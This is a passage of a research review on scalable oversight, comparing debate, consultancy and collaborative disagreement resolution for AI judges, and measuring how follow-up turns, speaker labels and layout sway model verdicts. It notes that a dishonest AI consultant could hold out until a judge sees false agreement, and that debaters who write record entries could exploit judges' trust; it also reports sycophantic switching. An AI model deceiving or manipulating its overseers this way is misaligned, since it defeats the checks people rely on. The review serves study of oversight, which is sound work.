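In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. Judges reached the same verdict with only the critic's opening as with the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, switched verdicts more often. Adding the rebuttals moved 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejecting the answer to accepting it and 28 from accepting to rejecting, but its error rate stayed almost the same.

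Giving the judge more argument from the proposer's side does not replace a critic. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that defended its own answer. The larger Qwen judge did not improve measurably, and the smaller one got worse.

The June post adds three sets of mathematics problems and gives macro-F1 for all four versions of what the judge sees:

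| Task | Judge | Answer alone | With proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
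| Maths | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes among these eight cases, because debate beat consultancy in both logic cases, in two of the three maths cases, and for the larger Qwen pair on code. The gpt-oss success on maths depends on the choice of baseline. That judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 when it also read the proposer's defence, and 0.746 with debate. Debate therefore offset the harm from a one-sided defence but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone.

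A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 is higher for judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, so debate could appear to help just by making judges less inclined to agree. The authors calculated that this effect could account for about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. All five gains also appeared in plain accuracy, though they were smaller, at 2.5 to 10.9 points.

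### Is there a capability threshold?

The June post attributes the successes and failures to a threshold in judge capability that varies with the type of task. Below it, judges summarise the critic's arguments instead of verifying them, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try. The results fit this account, but the authors inferred the threshold from the same few pairs it is meant to explain. Critics also seem to help little when the judge is nearly as capable, since the bigger Qwen judge gained little from a critic it could nearly match alone. In every pair, the critic and judge came from the same model family and may share blind spots.

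Earlier results offer some support. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They used weaker models, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. In one programming setup, judges endorsed 90% of wrong answers after debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when they saw only the answers. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that when a judge watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that one must be right, even when both are wrong.

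In the later paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute that 90% figure to faulty test questions. In one task, the date range was supposed to include both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and the benchmark counted the verdict as an error. An audit of the original benchmark flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, and the February experiments used a version that fixed only some of them.

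Faulty questions can't be the whole explanation, because debate also lost to consultancy on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are older and easier than ARC-AGI-2. With a single proposer and critic, GPT-5-nano judged correctly 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. The judge may have been too weak to use the criticism, but the quality of the speeches also mattered. When the debaters and consultants picked the best of four drafts for each speech, debate beat consultancy by 80.1% to 75.0%, its only win in the 16 conditions.

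However, a judge's overall capability does not fully predict how debate affects its accuracy. Carro and colleagues tested debates on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Before reading the debates, the judges GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85% of the time. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9%, though the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The debaters had to defend assigned sides, so every debate had a capable advocate for a false claim. In a proposer-critic debate, this happens only when the proposer makes a mistake or the critic objects to a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues found that critics wrongly objected in less than 2% of logic debates and 3% to 11% of programming debates.

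### Letting the experts settle the disagreement

If a weak judge can't decide between two experts, perhaps the experts should try to resolve their dispute first. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. That format doesn't require the two sides to narrow their dispute. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead ask two AI consultants to find the truth together. On each turn, a consultant reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step on which they really disagree, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The consultants stop when they agree or after five turns.

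The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two consultants had answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, are small, older models that answered only about 20% of the questions correctly without help. Their accuracy was 62.1% after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading two independent arguments, and 49.2% after a debate in which neither consultant could change its answer.

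These judges mostly trusted the consultants. The consultants agreed on at least 96% of questions, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the shared answer was right. The better consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before the discussion, so a supervisor who knew which consultant was better could have been slightly more accurate by skipping the discussion and using that consultant's initial answers.

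This trust misleads judges when the consultants agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, judges scored 38% to 39% after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had discussed their answers, compared with 57% to 58% when judges read the two original arguments separately. The discussion had replaced a visible disagreement with a false consensus that the judges had no reason to doubt. On the questions that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher on average with disagreement resolution than with debate. Stronger judges scored about three points lower, perhaps because they could learn from the open disagreement.

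Disagreement resolution therefore changes much more than format. The consultants write different arguments, and the judge learns whether either consultant changed its mind, which a debate can't reveal if its rules forbid debaters from switching answers. To isolate format, an experimenter would have to show one group of judges the original turns of a finished discussion and another group a list of the same arguments, points of dispute and changes of answer.

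The method also depends on honest consultants. Jiang and colleagues assume the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say debate is just as vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. But debate gives an opponent a reason to expose a lie. In a collaborative discussion, a dishonest consultant could hold its position until the other gave way, and the judge would then see two experts in agreement.

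### Would a neutral record prompt checking?

A record could make a judge more likely to check by stating exactly what there is to check. In the tree problem, the judge succeeded because the critic had reduced a question about a whole program to one about a small number. An entry that gives the input, the expected output and the actual output does the same without any argument. For the program that failed on 0, the entry would read "input 0, expected 1, printed 4". If software produced those values by running the program, the entry would also correct the critic's mistake about the output. That correction would change the content as well as the format, so a fair test of format would give the same three values to judges who read the critic's message.

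A record could also make a judge less careful. The gpt-oss judge's false row appeared in a neat table that looked the same as a table of real checks. The weak judges checked least often when they saw only an answer and a single critique, the format closest to a short record. The gpt-oss judge checked 16% of the time in that format and 31% with the full debate, and Qwen3-4B checked 25% and 53% of the time. The full debate contained more text as well as more turns, so the difference may have nothing to do with format.

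Checking can also lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. In one debate, both sides correctly said that a program worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it because of a bug that a condition on the line above made impossible. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to find a counterexample encouraged the judge to invent one. If a record comes from software that really ran the tests, a weak judge may be more accurate when it trusts the record than when it traces the code again.

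Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a record makes judges check more or trust more, because both can raise accuracy when the entries are true. An experimenter could plant the same false results in a record and in a conversation, at a rate low enough that judges still have reason to rely on the rest. If judges are more accurate with the record on true results but less accurate on false ones, the record has mainly increased their trust. If they are more accurate on both, it has probably led them to check more.

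## Does a conversational turn persuade a language model more than the same text set side by side?

Most language models adopt a counterargument more often when a user sends it as a reply than when the same text appears beside their first answer. The reply mainly makes them more willing to switch, and it hardly affects how well they tell good counterarguments from bad ones. Models' tendency to give way to the people they are talking to, known as sycophancy, could distort a judge's verdict if check results reach it as conversation. But a debate judge reading a finished transcript is in a different position from a model that a user has just contradicted.

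### The same counterargument in two places

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They had several models reason through each question. When two models disagreed, they used one model's reasoning as a counterargument to the other's answer. If that answer was wrong, the counterargument always came from a model that had answered correctly. Each of the eight models they tested had roughly 330 to 590 pairs of answer and counterargument, and its own answer was right in about half of them (40% for GPT-4.1 nano).

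One question asked which fallacy someone may commit by answering an argument with "Yeah, right. Like that's ever going to happen". Llama 4 Maverick chose "appeal to indignation". DeepSeek-V3 chose "horse laugh", which is correct because the remark mocks the argument without addressing it. In the follow-up condition, Maverick's answer appeared as an earlier turn, and the user then asked it to assess DeepSeek's reasoning and choose a final answer. In the side-by-side condition, the user presented both responses in a single message and asked which was correct, without saying that one was Maverick's.

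The table shows how often each model adopted the counterargument. Net correction is the switching rate when the first answer was wrong minus the switching rate when it was right.

| Model | Adopted as follow-up (%) | Adopted side by side (%) | Net correction, follow-up | Net correction, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
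| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6 | 66.1 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 46.1 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0 | 56.5 | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 53.4 | 22.4 | 35.8 |
| Average | 56.1 | 43.6 | 21.1 | 24.6 |

Seven of the eight models adopted the counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up turn than when it was shown side by side, though the overall differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini showed a statistically significant difference of 8.5 points in the opposite direction. The gap averages 12.5 points across all eight models, but 26 points for the three Llama models and only 4 for the other five. The improvement in net correction comes from two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. The other six average about 22.5 points in both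 conditions.

The wording of a follow-up mattered far more than whether it was a follow-up. Models switched 84.5% of the time when the user wrote only "The answer should be C", but 24.1% of the time when the user gave the same bare answer and asked the model to assess it, taking its earlier analysis into account. Longer arguments also persuaded more. With half of the reasoning cut, the formal follow-up succeeded 43.3% of the time, almost the same rate as the full reasoning side by side. A comparison between a chat and a record therefore needs closely matched phrasing, or the phrasing may produce most of the difference.

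### Willingness to switch and ability to judge

A model that switches more often isn't necessarily a worse judge, since some of its first answers are wrong. Signal-detection theory offers a way to separate the two. Suppose that each counterargument has a certain strength in the model's eyes, that correct ones are stronger on average, and that the model switches whenever the strength passes a threshold. Let *H* be the rate of switching when the first answer was wrong and *F* the rate when it was right. If the strengths follow two normal distributions with equal spread, then

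*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two distributions, so a model that cannot tell right from wrong scores 0. The threshold, *c*, is higher for a model that is more reluctant to switch.

Kim and Khashabi did not make this calculation. The last two columns apply the formulas to their published averages.

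| Presentation | *H* (%) | *F* (%) | Sensitivity *d*′ | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning as a follow-up | 66.4 | 45.2 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Full reasoning side by side | 55.7 | 31.1 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| "The answer should be X" | 92.9 | 75.7 | 0.77 | −1.08 |

Moving the counterargument from a follow-up to a side-by-side comparison raises sensitivity by only about 0.09 but raises the threshold by about 0.33. Averaging can distort these figures because the models have very different thresholds. When both values are calculated for each model and then averaged, sensitivity rises even less, from 0.64 to 0.68, and the threshold rises from −0.19 to 0.19. Side by side, sensitivity is higher in five models and lower in three, and the threshold is higher in every model except GPT-4o mini.

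The blunt assertion has a net correction of only 17.1 points, and Kim and Khashabi conclude that it induces sycophancy indiscriminately. Yet its sensitivity, 0.77, is the highest of the three. Models switched so often that *H* and *F* could differ only slightly, which keeps net correction low regardless of sensitivity. Sensitivity estimates based on rates this close to 100% depend heavily on the assumption of normal distributions, so the 0.77 is no reason to think that blunt assertions improve a model's judgement.

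How much damage a low threshold does depends on how often the first answer is right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the condition. If a fraction *a* of first answers is right, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*H* − *aF*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *H*/(*H* + *F*). With Kim and Khashabi's averages, this break-even point is about 59% for the follow-up and 64% side by side. Their sample was close to balanced, so switching helped in both conditions, by roughly 11 and 12 points of accuracy. If 80% of the first answers had been right and the switching rates had stayed the same, the follow-up would have cost 23 points and the side-by-side comparison 14. A capable judge facing mostly mistaken objections has a lot to lose from a low threshold, even if its sensitivity is unchanged.

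### What the follow-up bundles together

The follow-up differs from the side-by-side prompt in at least three ways: the counterargument comes from the user, the model has already committed to an answer, and the two arguments arrive one after the other. Kim and Khashabi also told the model to reply with just a letter in the follow-up, whereas in the side-by-side prompt they told it to analyse both lines of reasoning before it answered.

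That difference in instructions could explain all of the small gain in sensitivity. Lee asked models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With answers capped at 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. By the formulas above, its sensitivity rose from 0.22 to 0.93. Room to reason is less likely to explain the higher threshold, because the models Lee tested switched answers more often when they could write more.

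A model is probably harder to persuade with a follow-up when it can see its own earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. In some trials Gemma could see its own first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are random variation between attempts. Even so, seeing its first answer seems to make a model less likely to change it, so the effect of the user's reply must have been strong enough to outweigh this in most of Kim and Khashabi's models.

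The effect of an objection's timing varies between models. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, presents a user's objection either before or after the model answers, and reported that models gave in more often when the objection came first. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that at the two weakest of SycEval's four objection strengths, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues therefore added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points across five test conditions. When both objections named an answer, models gave in more often to the late one in three of the five conditions, by 14 to 33 points. Qwen3-4B gave in more often to the early one on multiple-choice questions, by 20 points, and showed no clear difference on open questions.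 A model that sees the objection first also has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of having already committed to an answer.

Another problem with SycEval is that its overall score counts any change in correctness as sycophancy. As *FIGS* (2026) points out, the score rises both when a model accepts a valid correction and when it gives in to empty pressure. The signal-detection calculation is meant to avoid this confusion between switching answers and judging badly.

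### A judge reading a finished transcript

A debate judge that reads a finished transcript has not yet given an answer for anyone to contradict or for it to defend, and it sees both sides' arguments before it first decides. In these respects the transcript resembles Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition, so their 12.5-point gap does not estimate what a neutral record would gain over a transcript. The transcript does still show the order of the speeches and the names of the speakers.

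The results apply more directly to judges that take part in the conversation, for example by questioning a consultant, announcing a provisional verdict between rounds, or considering a challenge after deciding. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested the last case with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which compared pairs of responses to 100 prompts. The verdicts were very stable when the judges repeated the task. When a follow-up message argued for the response that had lost, 49% of verdicts reversed, and claims that experts disagreed were especially effective. When Dutta and Moharir instead chose which response to argue for without regard to the verdict, 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges moved towards the favoured response no more than they did after a neutral request to reconsider. The challenges apparently did more to make verdicts unstable than to move them towards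 a particular response.

Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. A debate protocol could similarly collect the check results in one context and ask for the verdict in another, as Maiorino did with the table of oracle answers.

### When a task arrives in pieces

Conversation can also lower accuracy when nobody is arguing. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later turns.

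Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions were given in pieces over a conversation than when they were given all at once. This was true even though models could make several attempts in a conversation, which ended as soon as they produced a correct answer. In a third condition, the pieces arrived together in one message as a bulleted list, and models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from spreading the pieces over a conversation rather than from splitting and rewording the instructions. Smaller models did worse with the list, and Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku kept only 86% to 92%.

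The list and the conversation carry the same facts, but in the conversation the model has to respond before it has all of them, so the comparison doesn't test format alone. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and then relied on it when the real details arrived. They tested whether repetition would help by restating every piece in a final message, or by restating all the earlier pieces at each turn. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks.

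| Model | Original instruction | One list | In pieces | In pieces, final recap | In pieces, recap every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

With the final recap, the last message contained everything in the list, yet the models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than with the list alone. The recap did not undo the harm from the earlier turns. Similarly, adding a summary to a judge's conversation with an oracle may help less than giving the summary to a judge that hasn't seen the conversation.

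A judge that reads a completed debate doesn't have to reply along the way, so it should avoid most of this loss. That would explain why adding empty turns raised error far less, by 1.6 points, in Maiorino's test, where the judge already had the whole debate.

Later work still finds this loss, though its size varies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found it in all five models it tested, and a high score on the complete instruction did not guarantee a small loss. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), retrieving documents improves answers but doesn't remove the loss, partly because the search tool finds different documents when the question is split into fragments. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question of a medical dialogue to 59.0 on later ones, although the later questions were different and may have been harder.

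There are also signs that better models or training can reduce the loss. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 stayed correct on 76 of 100 items as the state of the conversation changed, while open models deteriorated much more. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) finds that rewarding models for correct answers, and for withholding an answer when information is missing, improves performance on instructions that come in pieces. A judge trained this way might lose little accuracy from an interactive format.

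### Who appears to be speaking

A finished transcript keeps the speaker labels of conversational format, while a neutral record would remove or replace them. In several experiments, models resisted a claim less when it was no longer attributed to a person, though one might expect them to resist it more.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer, such as 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). The wrong answer was presented either as a tool's output or as a statement from the user. All nine models adopted it more often when it came from the tool, and gave less weight to the answers they had favoured beforehand. Changing the tool's name made little difference. When the wrong answer came from the user, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" for all nine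 models. There was no calculator in either case, so the models were responding to a claim about where the number came from.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small open models answered a question, read six lines asserting the same wrong answer without attributing it to a speaker, and answered again. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2026), GPT-5.5 was shown a single wrong answer under different one-word labels on each of 500 questions. It answered 85.4% of these questions correctly when shown no wrong answer. The percentages for Hu and Qu are the share of right answers that became wrong, and those for Zhu and colleagues are the share of questions on which GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer it was shown.

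| Experiment | How the wrong answer appeared | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Qu | No answer asserted, only a request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Hu and Qu | From numbered people | 57.4 |
| Hu and Qu | No speaker | 66.5 |
| Hu and Qu | In a corrupted log | 67.7 |
| Hu and Qu | From a panel of experts | 79.4 |
| Hu and Qu | In a retrieved reference | 80.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | "Example:" | 11.4 |
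| Zhu and colleagues | "Evidence:" | 71.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | No label | 72.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | "Reference:" | 80.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | "Instruction:" | 95.6 |

Hu and Qu conclude that most of what looks like social pressure on models is a response to the repeated answer itself. Attributing the answer to ordinary people made it slightly less persuasive than leaving it unattributed, and anything that looked like expert evidence made it more persuasive. Their models were also poor at telling true assertions from false ones. Unattributed lines giving the correct answer turned 63.1% of wrong answers right, while false lines turned 66.5% of right answers wrong. The two figures come from different questions, and the false lines always gave the wrong option the model found most plausible.

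An example need not be true, so the label "Example:" changes what the text asserts and counts as content by Simon's definition, which makes its result less strange. The results for "Reference:" and "Instruction:" are harder to justify, since neither label makes a wrong answer to a factual question more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues told the model to reply with only the option letter, and adoption fell almost to zero on arithmetic problems that the model had to work out. Labels may therefore matter most when a judge can copy a conclusion without working it out.

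Models can also rely on claims that they are able to identify as wrong. Kawada and Kellis asked models separately whether a proposed solution to a logic problem was valid and whether they would use it. When solving the problem, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions that they correctly rejected when asked to check them. A judge could likewise recognise that an entry in a record is wrong and still rely on it in its verdict, unless the protocol makes the check part of the decision.

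Labels that mark a text as the judge's own work have smaller effects. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told 40 model versions that an answer was their own or another model's. The same text scored about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as the model's own. In a matched test of 34 versions, every version corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the label did not change any decisions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a larger difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them.

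The role in which a message is sent can matter as well as its words. Chat models receive messages in separate roles, such as system, developer, user and tool, and a programmer can either use the real role or just write its name in the text. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared the two methods using conflicting instructions. When an instruction came last, gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in a real developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as labelled text in a user message. When an instruction came first in tasks involving tools or files, every model tested was less likely to follow it in a real system message than as labelled text, possibly because the real role puts the instruction beside the tool descriptions, while labelled text comes after them. These experiments tested instructions rather than evidence, but they show that a record in a tool message may influence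 a model differently from the same record pasted into a user message.

Turning a debater's message into a record entry thus replaces a partisan speaker with something that looks like a tool or a reference. On this evidence, many models will believe the entry more readily, whether or not it is true. The extra trust should improve verdicts if the entries come from software that rarely makes mistakes, but it could make them worse if debaters can write or select the entries.

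## How much does layout alone change a model's answer?

A record of checks differs from a conversation in layout as well as apparent speaker. It may use headings, labelled fields or a table instead of running text. A new layout can change many verdicts without changing accuracy. If it turns 8% of verdicts from wrong to right and another 8% from right to wrong, 16% of verdicts change but the judge is no more accurate. The record's layout improves accuracy only if it reliably corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong.

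### The early experiments

In a prompt-format experiment, researchers present the same questions in several layouts and compare the model's accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that treats a prompt as a series of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". A program can then vary the labels' capitalization and punctuation, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options without changing the words.

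In one study, researchers tested Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each presented in ten random formats. The accuracy gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points on one task with Llama 2 13B. Larger models, instruction tuning and extra worked examples did not remove the gap. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points.

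The accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten formats overstates how much accuracy usually differs between two formats. If accuracy is normally distributed across formats, the best and worst of ten differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, and two formats picked at random differ by about 1.1. A best-to-worst gap of 7.5 points would then correspond to a typical difference of just under 3 points.

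*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested bigger changes by writing the same prompts in plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), and JSON and YAML (which label every field so that software can read it). On a broad set of exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. A GPT-4 version did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON. The widest gap was on programming problems, where another GPT-4 version solved 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with JSON.

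He et al. picked each model's best and worst formats after seeing the results, then tested whether the difference between them was significant. This overstates the significance of chance differences, but chance can't explain a 54-point gap.

### Some of the sensitivity was in the marking

Many benchmarks mark answers mechanically, for example by searching the model's reply for an exact string, or by ignoring the reply and checking which option letter the model gives the highest probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that these methods mark many correct answers wrong, and do so more often under some prompts than others.

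Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's score under mechanical grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they then gave a language model the correct answers and asked it whether each reply matched, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

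This undermines the largest figures from Sclar and colleagues, whose main results also came from ranking the options by probability. Hua and colleagues did not regrade those tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the 76-point gap would remain.

Some sensitivity remains even with careful marking. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of questions, and a mix of correct and incorrect for the other 27%. Two templates picked at random would disagree on about 4.5% of questions if only one template was the exception each time, or about 14.7% if the templates always split six to six. The templates differed in wording as well as layout, so layout alone probably accounts for less. *Brittlebench* (2026), which rewrites existing benchmarks without changing their meaning, also finds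 that the variability persists across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings.

### Verdicts change when nothing else does

We need to know how often a judge changes its verdict on an identical prompt before we can attribute a changed verdict to layout. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this by having four judges each repeat the same comparisons ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero.

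The chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%, and the disagreements were concentrated in a minority of cases. On one benchmark, 87.5% of its comparisons had the same result in all ten runs. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

This noise largely averages out over a benchmark. When Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the evaluation, none of the ten models being judged switched between an overall win and an overall loss against the baseline. But a supervisor who acts on a single verdict doesn't benefit from this averaging.

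*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine judges on items chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. The judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts, on average, across three tests that added no information: repeating the prompt, inserting a random string, and swapping the order of two arguments. Scripted pushback from a user had a much larger effect, changing 25% to 71% of verdicts.

Every record has to list its entries in some order, and that order can change a judge's verdict. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 changed its verdict on 1.5% of pairs in one benchmark and 0.9% in another when the two answers swapped places. Another judge, JEV, changed its verdict on 3.7% and 11.1%. JEV had changed none of its decisions across 96 repeated requests, so ordinary noise is unlikely to explain the higher figure. Order-dependent verdicts don't always come with low confidence. All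 of GPT-6's had confidence below 0.9, but 70% of Qwen3.5's had confidence of 0.9 or more.

These experiments swapped the order of two competing answers. A record with eight entries can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and swapping two answers shows little about how much a verdict depends on which entry comes first.

### Rearranging a judge's instructions

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) subtracted the noise in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read a log of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the agent had broken a written safety policy. The measure was

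excess changes = *P*(verdict changes after a rewrite) − *P*(verdict changes on an identical prompt).

One rewrite moved the policy's exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that the rewritten policy still meant the same thing.

| Judge | Changes on an identical prompt (%) | Excess changes after moving the exceptions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 2.7 |
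| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 |

For three of the four small judges, rearranging the text clearly changed verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the group, showed no excess over its own noise. But it was also one of the noisiest judges, and subtracting the noise can hide an effect in such a judge. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) explain in *JudgeSense* that a judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, so they leave out any result where the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

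Their own experiment changed the wording of the instructions rather than the layout, for 25 judges and 880 items. After accounting for noise, agreement fell by 18 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five, and by 3 to 6 points when they chose between two labels. A debate judge picking a winner also chooses between two labels. Because the verdict comes from such a short list, the objection about careless marking has little force here.

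Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. This changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Some of those changes must be noise, since GPT-5.4-mini, the judge with the highest figure, changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when the prompts were identical. But most of the changes went from "safe" to "unsafe", perhaps because the details made the policy look stricter. A record of checks often includes similar details, such as timestamps and reference numbers, which may also change verdicts.

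### The same document in four file formats

The largest effects come from documents that users upload as files. For *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 cases from medical exams, decisions about which patient to treat first, decisions involving people's social characteristics, and credit records. They extracted the facts of each case into a common form and wrote them out as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV (a table with commas between the columns). They then uploaded each file three times to document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, which used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. Some of these models are old by current standards.

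On average, the four formats did not all produce the same decision in 41% of cases. Noise alone would cause some disagreement. If any two runs of the same file disagree 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, four runs will not all agree about 9% or 10% of the time. The observed 41% is far higher, but it varied greatly between services and formats.

The table compares each format with plain text on the two sets of cases that have correct answers. The averages are calculated from the published results for each service, with ranges in brackets.

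| Format | Decisions that differed from plain text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 6.6 (1.9 to 23.6) | −0.3 (−3.3 to +5.0) |
| JSON | 11.5 (1.2 to 33.2) | −2.8 (−16.6 to +6.9) |
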